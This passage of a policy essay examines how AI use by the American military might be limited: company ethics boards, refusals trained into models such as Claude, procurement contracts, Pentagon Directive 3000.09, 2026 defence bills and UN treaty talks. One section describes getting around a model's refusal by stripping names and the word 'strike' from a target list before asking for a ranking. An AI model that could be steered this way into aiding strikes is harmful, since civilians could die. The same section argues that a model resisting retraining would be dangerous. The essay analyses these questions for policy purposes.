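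His list also includes formal safeguards that failed, which Hassabis could cite to support his own view. But the ethics board is poor evidence of how a board acts under pressure, because it barely operated. It had no published members or powers, and Google lost almost nothing by shutting it down. The 2018 principles lasted longer and may have done some good, since Google cited them when it withdrew from the JEDI competition.

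The record supports Kirsch's criticism of personal trust better than it supports any particular board. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* concludes that society cannot rely on people with strong ethical views to stand firm. Anthropic's leaders did stand firm in February 2026, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that they would.

Hassabis supports some outside structures. In 2026 he called for an American standards body to test the most advanced AI models, with companies taking part voluntarily at first. His proposal addresses dangerous abilities in new models and would not determine what Google may sell to an army.

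### Limits trained into the model

A trained refusal is the only one of these limits that can block a request when the developer cannot monitor its model. If an officer on a sealed network asks the model to pick people to kill, it can decline even if nobody in the unit has read the usage policy.

Anthropic has made the most ambitious attempt to train in more than a list of forbidden topics. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that it uses in training. Anthropic uses the document mostly to explain why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

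The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic can train a specialised model differently, and the Pentagon's version of Claude keeps only some of the usual safety training. The public therefore cannot learn from the constitution what Claude would refuse on a classified network.

A trained refusal cannot bind the developer, because the developer chose the training and can supply another version, as the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract illustrates. Anthropic generally wants Claude to put safety, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other aims. A model that follows this instruction will not try to stop Anthropic from retraining it, even to remove a refusal. Anthropic has a good reason for this priority, since it may have trained in a mistaken value without noticing, and a model that resisted correction would then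 be dangerous. But the priority also means that Claude's values cannot serve as a veto over Anthropic's decisions.

Users can get around refusals too. An analyst could remove the names and the word "strike" from a target list and ask a model to rank the entries by importance. Nothing in the request would show that the ranking will be used to choose whom to bomb.

Another objection to relying on a model's conscience is political. If officials and the public believe Claude would refuse to take part in an atrocity, they may see less need for inspectors, records or laws. The developer would then write the model's values, test whether the training had worked and report the results, all without outside checks. After a bad strike, a commander could point out that the model had not objected, as if that were evidence the order was lawful.

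Defenders of the approach can reply that refusals and outside accountability compensate for each other's weaknesses. A refusal may prevent harm that an inspector would usually find only afterward, and an inspector could notice if the next version of the model no longer refused. Congress could, for example, require developers to record every change in what a military model refuses and show the record to an official with a security clearance. A published constitution would also help, because outsiders can test the public model against it.

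The reply is convincing only if someone outside the company has that access. Outsiders can now test the public version of Claude, but not the Pentagon's.

### Tillipman's case against governing by contract

The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman calls the present American system "regulation by contract". She thinks the main problem is that officials are using purchasing agreements to settle questions about surveillance and killing that such agreements were never meant to answer. Unlike a contract, which binds only those who signed it, a statute follows a public debate and lasts until the legislature changes it. Tillipman points out, for example, that public backlash led to the amendment of OpenAI's surveillance clause without any formal legal review, and that Altman announced the new terms in a social media post.

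Unlike most customers, the government can end an ordinary federal contract whenever it chooses and order changes to the work. The Trump administration was also cutting back the general rules for federal purchasing, which made the terms each supplier negotiated even more important.

Contracts also tend to leave out people whom neither side represents. Rosen, the Oxford researcher, notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Turner's framework gives foreigners some protection, though less than it gives Americans.

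Tillipman's argument about what contracts cannot do is persuasive, but it does not show that developers should stop negotiating limits while they wait for Congress. A contract term in force today may protect people even if Congress never passes a bill. Purchasing rules can also help if Congress writes them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. The policy group reasons that many failures come from a system's design, and that an operator can do little about them once the system is in the field. Such a requirement would apply to every supplier, so a developer could not gain an advantage by offering to skip it.

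### Directive 3000.09 and who can amend it

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, according to Breaking Defense. Kathleen Hicks approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023, when she held the same post. The department can therefore rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though the AI developers that supply the military cannot.

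The directive sets out how the Pentagon must review and test autonomous weapons. When the department released the 2023 version, an official said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

Rosen observes that revising such a directive usually takes a long time, but on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to update it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September.

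Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

The wording matters in part because some systems can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A policy change could remove the human decision from such a weapon without any new engineering. It could also loosen the ban in OpenAI's contract on directing autonomous weapons, which depends partly on Pentagon policy.

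The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use such weapons on a larger scale. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The bills of 2026

Congress could turn the directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from weakening it on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules of this kind into its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, which closely follow a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

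The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and adds requirements to make it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Another provision would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

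The rules would not slow the adoption of autonomous weapons much. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so the testing requirement might have little effect. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several competing Democratic proposals.

An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes might still comply, since the article includes no minimum time for each decision. But an inspector could later use the records to find out how quickly the officer worked and what the system showed. No published term in OpenAI's or Google's contracts provides for this kind of check.

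A bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require meaningful human control and, for five years, a check of each AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI, according to *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. These requirements would directly affect the ranking of strike targets.

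Most company red lines do not cover tools that help soldiers find, rank and approve targets. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that these red lines set "a remarkably low bar" and that focusing on weapons with no human involvement distracts from the targeting tools companies are already building. The criticism applies to both of Anthropic's limits and, to a lesser extent, to the Senate draft. Turner's standard partly avoids it by covering AI components in a targeting system and requiring people to genuinely evaluate their recommendations.

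None of these provisions was law by mid-October 2026. The House had passed its version of the defence bill over the summer, but on 14 July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to begin debating its own (50 to 46, according to MeriTalk). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include robust limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

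Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades and will probably pass one again, but the two chambers can still drop or soften the AI provisions when they negotiate a common text. Separate bills are less likely to pass, and they lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

A statute would be much harder to reverse than any policy a developer writes, because changing it takes both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. The public could also read any amendment. The statute could still be hard to enforce. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but it may not learn what happens in a classified operation, and American courts have rarely let foreign civilians sue over military strikes.

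### The UN talks

An international treaty would bind governments, including those that buy from developers that set no limits. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to conclude a binding ban by the end of 2026.

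The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from one. The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, but the resolution did not require any country to give up a weapon.

Even a successful treaty would allow countries to leave. Under the existing convention, a government must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. This rule is far stronger than the 30 days in Turner's framework, and it stops a government from leaving when it is likely to be most tempted to. A government that expects a war can still leave in time. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they would leave the separate treaty that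 bans anti-personnel landmines.
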